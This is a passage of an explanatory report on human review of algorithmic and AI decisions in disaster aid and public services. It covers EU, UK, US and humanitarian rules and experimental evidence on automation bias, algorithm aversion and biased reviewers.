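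The line is harder to draw in emergencies. The Commission regards a wildfire system as high-risk if it recommends where to send crews, even though staff make the decision. It exempts a system that interprets flood or fire data before a probable emergency to help commanders position crews and equipment, because it considers this preparatory work. General flood forecasting is outside the emergency entry. A supplier could probably move a product from one group to another by rewording its output from "send two crews here" to "highest risk here", and a tired commander might act on both in the same way.

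### What the Act leaves out

The Commission explicitly excludes home insurance from the high-risk list, so a model that sets a household's flood premium is not high-risk under the insurance entry, regardless of how the premium affects the household's budget. Other supervisors oversee insurers, but under different rules.

Many charities are outside it too. The Commission considers a private body to be acting on behalf of a public authority if the authority has delegated the activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. This excludes bodies that act on their own behalf, whether voluntarily or because a law obliges them to. A charity that distributes a ministry's grants under contract would therefore have to comply, but one running its own cash programme, as GiveDirectly did in Florida, would not, even if it used the same software for families in the same position.

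Annex III covers relocation only in part. Its migration entry concerns people who want to enter or stay in EU territory, so it could apply to someone who flees a flood across a border but not to a village that moves inland. Annex III also doesn't clearly cover a model that ranks villages by exposure, since the model assesses places. A system that decides which families get the new houses first would be much closer to the Commission's example of ranking applicants for social housing.

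### Who must review, and with what powers

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, here the software firm, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

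The official who clears 150 refusals a day has almost none of this. The firm would be at fault for a screen that doesn't show her the file, and the agency would be at fault for not giving her the authority to award a grant.

However, the Act does not require anyone to approve each grant decision. It might be enough for staff to monitor the system and step in when needed ("human on the loop") rather than approve every decision ("human in the loop"). Article 14 requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm the match. The Act also does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Anyone who copies Article 14 into a contract will have a sensible list of abilities that reviewers need, but will still need a way to check whether the reviewers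 have them.

Article 26 also requires the agency to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These rules make the agency somewhat answerable to the families, but do not require it to reconsider the decision.

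These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and those sections contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the classification rules in the delayed part, so applicants probably can't rely on it any sooner. Systems already on the market at the start date are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

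### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to simple formulas as well as AI, and to charities and home insurers as well as public authorities, as long as they process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

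An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public grant agency would more likely rely on a law, so the families' right to contest a refusal would depend on the safeguards in that law and on ordinary administrative appeals.

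In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve an automated decision. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so any human approval might seem to put a decision outside it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a woman's ability to repay. A bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

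The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, which was plainly automated. The score also had a significant effect, because a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the bank would not know how the agency had arrived at the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

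If the same reasoning applies to public grants, the software firm's "refuse" is the real decision, and the official's click doesn't change that. This would extend the ruling modestly, since it concerned credit contracts. The legal question would then depend on how often officials depart from the recommendation and what they look at first. The reasoning is harder to apply to a damage score for a whole district, which is not obviously personal data.

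In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. The downstairs family could then learn that the agency would have processed their application if the tool had read the flat number. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone drafting a requirement should check the current text.

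### British and American rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. The new provisions allow more automation than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act sets no minimum level of knowledge, time or authority for reviewers, but the official with 150 blind approvals would be unlikely to meet the test under any interpretation.

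In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, a person's access to housing, insurance or essential government services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems. They must test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the people it affects access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

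Unlike the EU's list, this definition can include property insurance, because it does not single out life and health policies. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, not a state's grant office or a charity. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, and an emergency is an obvious time to do so. The memorandum gives private citizens little basis to sue, and a later administration can replace it, just as this memorandum replaced a 2024 version.

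### What aid agencies promise

These laws only partly bind the organisations that deliver much of the world's disaster aid. The United Nations has immunity from legal process, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) have similar protection under agreements with many host states. National Red Cross societies don't have this protection. The German Red Cross, for example, must obey the GDPR like any other German organisation, so the law that protects a family can depend on which part of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement holds its data.

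In *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022), UN organisations committed themselves to ten principles, one of which requires human oversight, including the ability to override a system's decision. Under the same principle, UN bodies must not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions, or others affecting fundamental rights, to AI. Decisions about food or shelter after a cyclone could easily fall within this wording. The ICRC has taken a similar position on armed conflict, calling for human control and judgement wherever AI is used in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives.

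Neither commitment specifies how much time a reviewer should have or how a family can obtain a review. The organisations mostly enforce the commitments themselves. The ICRC has its own data-protection rules and an independent commission to oversee them, which is more than many organisations offer. However, a family refused aid by a UN agency cannot normally ask a national court to apply the ethical principles. Donors may have more influence, since they can make a grant conditional on a working appeals process.

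A promise to review AI also depends on staff knowing where AI is used. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital-rights group Access Now, drew on 70 interviews across the humanitarian, public, academic and private sectors, along with workshops and documents. It found that algorithmic systems mostly enter aid organisations "by the backdoor". Suppliers add them through updates and add-ons to software the organisations already use. Staff also experiment with AI tools on their own, faster than their employers adopt them.

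Routine software updates can undermine any rule that takes effect when an organisation adopts a system. If a supplier adds a risk score to a beneficiary database in an update, nobody decides to adopt it and nobody appoints a reviewer. Coppi argues that price-based purchasing can't deal with this because it was designed for products that stay the same. He recommends that aid groups assume any outside digital system may contain an algorithm, especially if they can't audit it. He considers software that organisations develop themselves, with open-source components and trusted suppliers, the safest option, but thinks most can't afford it in the short to medium term. Office software has gained AI assistants through similar updates, so the basic mechanism is familiar, but Access Now campaigns on these issues, and interviews can't show how many such tools influence who gets aid.

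### Green's case against relying on oversight

The most direct challenge to these rules comes from Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 documents containing official requirements or guidance on human oversight. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by their central principle:

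| Approach | Documents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or extra rights for people if there is none |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person who makes the final decision and may override the algorithm |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information |

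None of the seven documents in the last group defined "meaningful" precisely. The survey predates the final AI Act, the SCHUFA ruling and the UK's new test, and a quarter of its sample concerns two kinds of American tool, so its counts don't describe today's law, although its categories still fit it well.

Green alleges two flaws in these policies. The first is that they rely on reviewers to tell good recommendations from bad ones. In his reading of the experiments, people do this poorly, and training and explanations don't solve the problem. The second is that oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agency leaders can promote a tool as precise, then blame its operator when it fails. He cites Austria's employment service, which promoted an algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, then responded to criticism by calling it only a "second opinion".

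Green also finds a contradiction in a ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change an outcome. If it may, the court has to decide whether the score is good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion doesn't settle that. The same applies to an agency that defends its grant tool by insisting that officials decide everything. The agency has no reason to pay for the tool unless it changes who gets money, and if it does, the agency has to justify it.

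Green proposes moving the main safeguard to before adoption, when an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable. Some uses should be banned. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where little discretion is needed, a trustworthy algorithm can make most of the decisions. Where much discretion is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. An agency that plans to rely on human oversight would have to show that people can provide it, through experiments on lay people and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring after launch.

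The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on a surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval, and on the American procedure in which federal agencies publish a draft rule and respond to comments. This demanding kind of rule approval could have helped both families. Testing before adoption could have exposed the faulty address match, and people living in inherited houses might have objected to the title requirement during public comment.

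### Urgency, and whether a weak review is better than none

This proposal is hard to apply in disasters because public consultation can take months, while GiveDirectly's money usually arrived within a day of enrolment. In doubtful cases, Green would let people decide without the algorithm, but if that means sending inspectors to every house, families may wait weeks in damaged homes. He notes that agencies that reject a tool can still make other reforms, which is true over a few years but not in the week after a hurricane.

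Most of the delay is avoidable, because hurricanes and floods return to the same places. An agency could test its tool and publish its weights before the season starts, then use the tool at once if a storm meets the conditions in the approval. Anticipatory action already works this way. The harder case is a disaster the approval doesn't cover, such as a flood when the tool was tested on wind damage. An authorisation that expires after a few weeks, and that lets the agency use the tool to grant aid but not to refuse it, would limit the harm. It would also cost money, because some households would receive aid they don't qualify for.

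It's unclear who should give the approval for an international charity. Green wrote about governments, which have voters and councils. People in a flooded district of Malawi did not elect a foreign charity's board, and their own government may have reasons to exclude some of them. A local committee could review the plan, but it might represent the better-connected residents.

A more basic defence of current rules is that even a weak review is better than none, because a hurried official will catch some errors. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many of an algorithm's errors. Some aid decisions should also be easier to check than the forecasts of reoffending that figure heavily in his evidence. For example, an official with the file can check whether two flat numbers match.

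But reviewers can also add errors. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 1,000 applications wrong. If reviewers correct 30 of these and wrongly change 10 correct results, the errors fall to 60. If they wrongly change 40, the errors rise to 90. An agency can tell whether review is reducing errors only if it records overrides and what later proved correct.

A weak review can also deprive people of legal rights. Where legal protections apply only if a decision is solely automated, an agency that adds a token approver may no longer owe people human intervention or a chance to contest the result. The SCHUFA ruling and the UK's test make it harder for agencies to avoid these duties this way, but a family would still have to prove that the approver did nothing useful, and the agency holds the evidence. A drafter can avoid the problem by giving people the right to contest a refusal whether or not an official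 approved it.

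## How reviewers behave when an algorithm advises them

An official who approves 95 of every 100 recommendations may be careless or may have a very good tool. To find out which, a researcher has to know the right answer in each case and check whether the official disagreed with the tool more often when it was wrong.

Reviewers can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an official refuses a family because the tool marked its application as a duplicate, although the file shows a different flat number. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an aid worker never visits a flooded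 street because the damage map shows it as intact. Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to disregard advice that would have improved their decisions, often because they have seen the algorithm get something wrong.

### Hiring and lending staff in Germany and Italy

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the online experiment, which involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking.

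The team first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much to pay back of a 100-point loan that had grown to 300. The team then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

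Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
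|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Bankers: points repaid if they had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recruiters: sums solved if they had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

People without AI chose applicants no better than chance, and access to AI did not improve their choices. Always following the AI's advice would have improved them, though probably by less than the table shows. The team trained the models on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on a separate group, so the advice would probably have been less accurate for new applicants.

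Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, despite the warning, and rated the two models about equally fair and accurate.

The advice still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, participants tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

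People who so often ignored the AI still picked up its bias. Even a weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a man and a woman who are equally good, and biased advice raises the man's chance from 50% to 55%. Men would get about 550 of the jobs and women about 450, though no single employer's choice would look suspicious.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the results, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but the second depends on whether the people using the model are compared with people who had no AI or with the model alone. People with the generic model discriminated against women more than people with no AI did. But they followed the model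 so loosely that they probably weakened its bias as well as its accuracy, so even fewer women might have got the jobs if the model had chosen alone.

### Accepting wrong advice

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington in which people seem to have followed biased advice more closely. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the advice.

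The four candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the AI made no visible mistake on any one shortlist, and nothing in the files gave them a reason to reject its recommendation. An official deciding between two equally damaged houses would be in the same position.

Reviewers can also accept errors because they check something easier than whether the decision is correct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who supervise AI agents, programs that plan and write code largely by themselves. The developers understood the technology unusually well, but they still found the agents' code hard to review and needed shortcuts. One was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers call this efficient, rather than perfect, oversight. An aid official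 might similarly take a complete set of documents as proof that a refusal was right. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

In earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. Much of this research involved pilots, doctors and operators of industrial control systems.

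Even accurate advice can make a decision worse, because it draws attention to whatever the algorithm measures. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 people without special training to make simulated government decisions. In one task, participants decided on government loans, sometimes with a risk score. The score made them more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

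Even an accurate risk score could lead these participants to give less. A government lends to people partly because a bank might not, so officials should consider need as well as risk, and a risk score makes it easier to give risk too much weight. Something similar could happen in the repair-grant agency if the screen showed the probability of fraud but no measure of how badly the family needed its house back.

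### Rejecting advice that would have helped

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the European experiment, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of 55% fits that reading, but it might also mean that participants took little care over twelve online choices about strangers. Their choices were not random, though, since they tended to pick younger applicants and those with more education, higher incomes and better interviews. They seem to have had a firm idea of a good applicant, but it did little to help them predict who would add up numbers quickly.

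Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest why professionals might be reluctant to follow an AI's advice. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, especially soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They were happy to let AI analyse data but less willing to let it guide a decision. They also complained that nobody told them how their choices had turned out, so they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

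Low compliance also occurs outside experiments. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) cites an earlier study which found that the score recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

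These figures show that buying a tool may change little. An aid agency that adopted a damage model to send money faster could find its staff still approving the same kinds of applications at the same speed. The figures can't show that the judges were wrong, because a judge may have good reasons that the score does not cover.

### The average across 106 experiments

Experiments differ so much that an average is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI.

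People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

If the law or its own principles prevent an agency from letting a tool refuse people by itself, its realistic choice is between officials with a tool and officials without one, and the average result favours giving them the tool. An agency that could automate the decision needs to know whether review by officials makes the tool's decisions better or worse.

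That seems to depend on who is better at the task. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier set of experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
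|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. Someone who can tell two species of bird apart will notice when the AI confuses them, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no sound basis for disagreeing with it and so overrides good advice as well as bad.

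If this carries over, requiring human review will work best for questions that officials could answer well on their own. They can probably compare flat numbers well, but may not be able to predict repair costs from an aerial photograph, even if they have inspected houses for years.

Across the experiments, two popular remedies, explaining the AI's advice and showing its confidence, had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The type of task mattered more. When participants chose between fixed options, as in most aid decisions, people and AI together did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.27.

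Results varied widely around the averages, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The experiments covered tasks that researchers had chosen to study, with participants ranging from doctors to online workers, and they all predate the AI systems now in use. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so an agency would have to test on its own cases whether its staff still have the advantage they would have had in 2022.

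### Why two American studies seem to disagree

Two studies of American risk scores appear to conflict on whether reviewers can catch errors. One found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly, while the other found that staff departed from a score more often when it was wrong.

The first study is a laboratory experiment that Green and Chen ran in 2018 with 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The control group saw only the profiles, while the other group also saw a risk score. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what had happened. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

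People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score itself. Their opinion of its accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy, and those who were more confident tended to do worse. This suggests that they could not tell when to rely on the score. The results don't show whether it helped them, because they might have done even worse without it.

The second study used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The highest-risk calls were labeled "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

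The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family's earlier contacts with the authorities, for example, might not have counted. As a result, some workers had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. This gave them a rare chance to study how professionals deal with errors in real cases, since researchers could not ethically have caused such a fault themselves.

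They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers clearly used it. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they did not follow it blindly:

- **Scores that were too low:** of calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher, and only around 30% of the others. Among those they investigated, caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the families with an understated score, compared with 15% of the rest.
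- **Scores that were too high:** workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label, but 57% of those that should not have had one. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

Workers were less likely to follow a mistaken label, but they still investigated more than half of the families that had one. An unnecessary investigation can seriously harm a family. Workers were much better at noticing when the tool had understated the danger to a child. This may be because a call can contain something alarming, such as a neighbour's description of an injury, while it is harder to tell from a call that there is nothing to worry about.

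Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Green and Chen compared people's accuracy with the score's. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff departed more often from faulty scores than from sound ones. Staff could do that and still be less accurate than a tool that worked properly.

The reviewers also had very different information. The call workers heard the report and could open the family's records, which still showed the missing history. The online participants saw the five facts that the score already used, plus the defendant's race and gender. This gave them almost no legitimate way to spot an error, and the two added details invited prejudice. The call workers had also learned to judge these reports before the tool arrived, and a child might be hurt if they misjudged one.

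De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to records and earlier experience probably mattered, but they could not vary either, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also wonder whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, since those workers would never have worked without it.

In the Allegheny result, "wrong" means different from what the model would have shown with the correct data. The study therefore shows that people can notice when a computer has misread a record that they can read for themselves. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice a flaw in the model itself, such as giving too much weight to a family's past use of public services. Flaws of that kind should be caught during rule approval.

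### Following advice that fits a belief

People may also accept advice only when it agrees with what they already think, which researchers call selective adherence. This can make the process unfair even when the algorithm is fair, because reviewers override it in one group's favour but not in another's.

In Green and Chen's online experiment, participants were 25.9% more strongly influenced by the risk score to raise their estimate of risk when the defendant was Black. When they overrode the score, they were 36.4% more likely to go above it for Black defendants. A Black defendant could therefore be worse off whether participants followed the score or overrode it.

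Evidence from real courts is similar. Research on bail in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began using risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more often, so white defendants benefited more from recommendations to release.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for the same tendency. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this. It also found that participants followed both human and algorithmic advice more often when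 it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

The third experiment is the most relevant to public agencies because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to the danger. If so, the effect might fade, and officials elsewhere, who may have had no such warning, might not show it.

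The European experiment is more ambiguous on this point. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' own preferences had no more influence with AI than without it. Participants preferred applicants from their own country in both cases, and the AI neither strengthened nor weakened their prejudices. The researchers also conclude that participants followed the generic model more when its preferences matched their own. This is a weaker test, because a person who prefers German applicants will often agree with a model that does too, even if she ignores its advice.

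In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers were more willing to follow the tool against Black families or families in poor neighbourhoods. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. These mixed results make it hard to predict whether a given set of reviewers will follow advice selectively. To find out, an agency would have to compare how often its own staff override the advice for different groups of people.

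### Experiments with emergency and crisis staff

Few studies test an algorithm in real emergencies with a fair comparison. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) does so through a randomised trial in Copenhagen. Software analysed emergency calls as they happened and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers received alerts for a random half of the flagged calls and handled the rest as usual.

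The software flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they received an alert and 90.5% when they did not. If alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the trial did not establish that alerts help.

Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the flagged arrests, which left little room for improvement. They also had reason to be sceptical, because about seven in eight alerts were for calls that were not confirmed cardiac arrests. A person who receives many false alarms may sensibly pay less attention to each alert, and so benefit less from the correct ones. Similarly, if a tool searches thousands of houses for a rare kind of damage, most of the houses it flags could be sound, even if it rarely misclassifies a sound house.

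Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, studied a task closer to the work of an aid agency. They gave experienced crisis analysts and decision-makers a simulated epidemic with biased data. The analysts often failed to correct the data even when they noticed the bias, because they put quick results first. They passed their findings on to decision-makers, who acted on them. Participants later tended to stick with the conclusions they had already reached.

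The exercise was exploratory, and the participants worked with biased data rather than an algorithm's recommendation. Still, training analysts to recognise missing data would not have helped these participants much, since they had already recognised it but needed time to act and an employer who wanted them to.

### How far the findings apply to disaster work

None of these researchers observed people deciding on disaster grants, climate-insurance claims or relocation. The closest tasks they studied involved simulated government loans, child-protection calls, emergency calls and a simulated epidemic. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a relief official would accept a wrong refusal. The kinds of conditions in which reviewers do better or worse may still carry over.

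The type of question is one such condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the facts, such as a fault in an engine, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do, which nobody can be sure of. Disaster work includes both kinds of question. Whether water entered a house last Tuesday is a matter of fact, so the danger may be that officials accept the damage map without checking it. How often a village will flood over the next 30 years is a forecast, and officials who distrust the model may replace it with their own impressions, which could be less accurate.

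Time pressure probably makes disaster reviewers less reliable than those in most of these studies. Earlier research links time pressure to over-reliance on algorithms, and the crisis analysts gave up on correcting their data to finish sooner. But a ministry may spend years on relocation, so officials who rank villages have time to visit them. These officials are more likely to face political pressure than tight deadlines.

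The most encouraging finding, that the Allegheny workers could catch errors, is less reassuring when data is missing. They could do so because they had another source of information and the records they opened were still correct. After a cyclone, the tool and the reviewer may both depend on the same satellite image, in which cloud covers a valley. Looking at the image again would give the reviewer no more information than the tool had, so the reviewer would need another source, such as a phone call to someone in the valley if the phones are working.

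Local knowledge can provide that second source. A municipal engineer may know that a certain street always floods from the drains, which an aerial photograph of its roofs won't show. That resembles the bird task, in which people used their greater knowledge to improve on the AI's answers. But the professionals in the European experiment also believed that they could judge individual cases better, and their choices were no better than chance and favoured applicants of their own nationality. A local official who knows which houses flooded may also be related to some of the families affected, so an agency has reason to ask for the evidence behind an override.

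Relief agencies often hire temporary staff after a disaster. Recruits who use the tool from the start have never learned to assess a claim without it, unlike the experienced workers in Allegheny. They are more like the online participants in Green and Chen's experiment, especially if their screens show only the facts that the tool has already used. Temporary staff may also face few consequences for a wrong refusal, and may have no colleague who will later ask them about it.

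Feedback is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. A dispatcher may learn within minutes whether the patient's heart had stopped. An aid official seldom learns that a refusal was wrong, because the family moves in with relatives or gives up. If she wrongly approves a grant, an auditor may find the error a year later. She therefore hears more about her wrong approvals than her wrong refusals, and could become stricter over time without becoming more accurate. Allegheny County has a similar problem, because caseworkers visit only the families whose calls were selected for investigation. A village that is not relocated may not flood for 20 years, and the officials who ranked it will have retired by then.

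## Where human judgement enters disaster relief

Before relief money reaches a family, somebody has to decide when to release it, which places to serve and which households to pay. The first decision relies mainly on a forecast, the second on a damage map and the third on case files. The order matters because even a careful caseworker can't help a family whose district nobody selected.

### Committees and fixed triggers

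In anticipatory action, an agency can leave the release of money to a committee or tie it to a trigger. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) compare the two in *Managing basis risks effectively*, drawing on a survey of 28 practitioners and interviews with six. They don't claim the sample is representative, so the study is more useful for explaining how the schemes work than for measuring how well they work.

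The Start Fund, run by a network of aid organisations, relies on a committee of experts. Its members can weigh a forecast against anything else they know, such as a political crisis, needs left over from an earlier disaster or how much money the fund has left. This lets the fund respond to threats that nobody could have written a trigger for. Its alerts have covered an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and an expected jump in cross-border displacement in Costa Rica. Committee members can see most of the evidence and change the outcome, so they meet the conditions for responsibility about as well as anyone in disaster relief. Membership rotates and decisions are transparent, which helps outsiders hold the committee to account.

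Under the IFRC's forecast-based financing protocols, a trigger releases the money and starts the agreed actions without anyone assessing the particular storm. People exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose and approve the forecast, the threshold and the actions.

Thompson and Gibbins describe the choice between a committee and a trigger as a trade-off between adaptability and consistency. A committee can adapt to circumstances, but it is slower, may treat similar forecasts differently and is open to group biases. A trigger is fast and treats the same forecast the same way every time, but it can't take account of anything its designers left out. Speed matters for cyclones because they often leave only two or three days to act. Suppose a committee releases money for one district and a month later refuses a second district with the same forecast. People in the second district would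 find it hard to tell whether the committee had a good reason, such as a road closure that would have stopped the trucks, or its members were embarrassed by the last false alarm.

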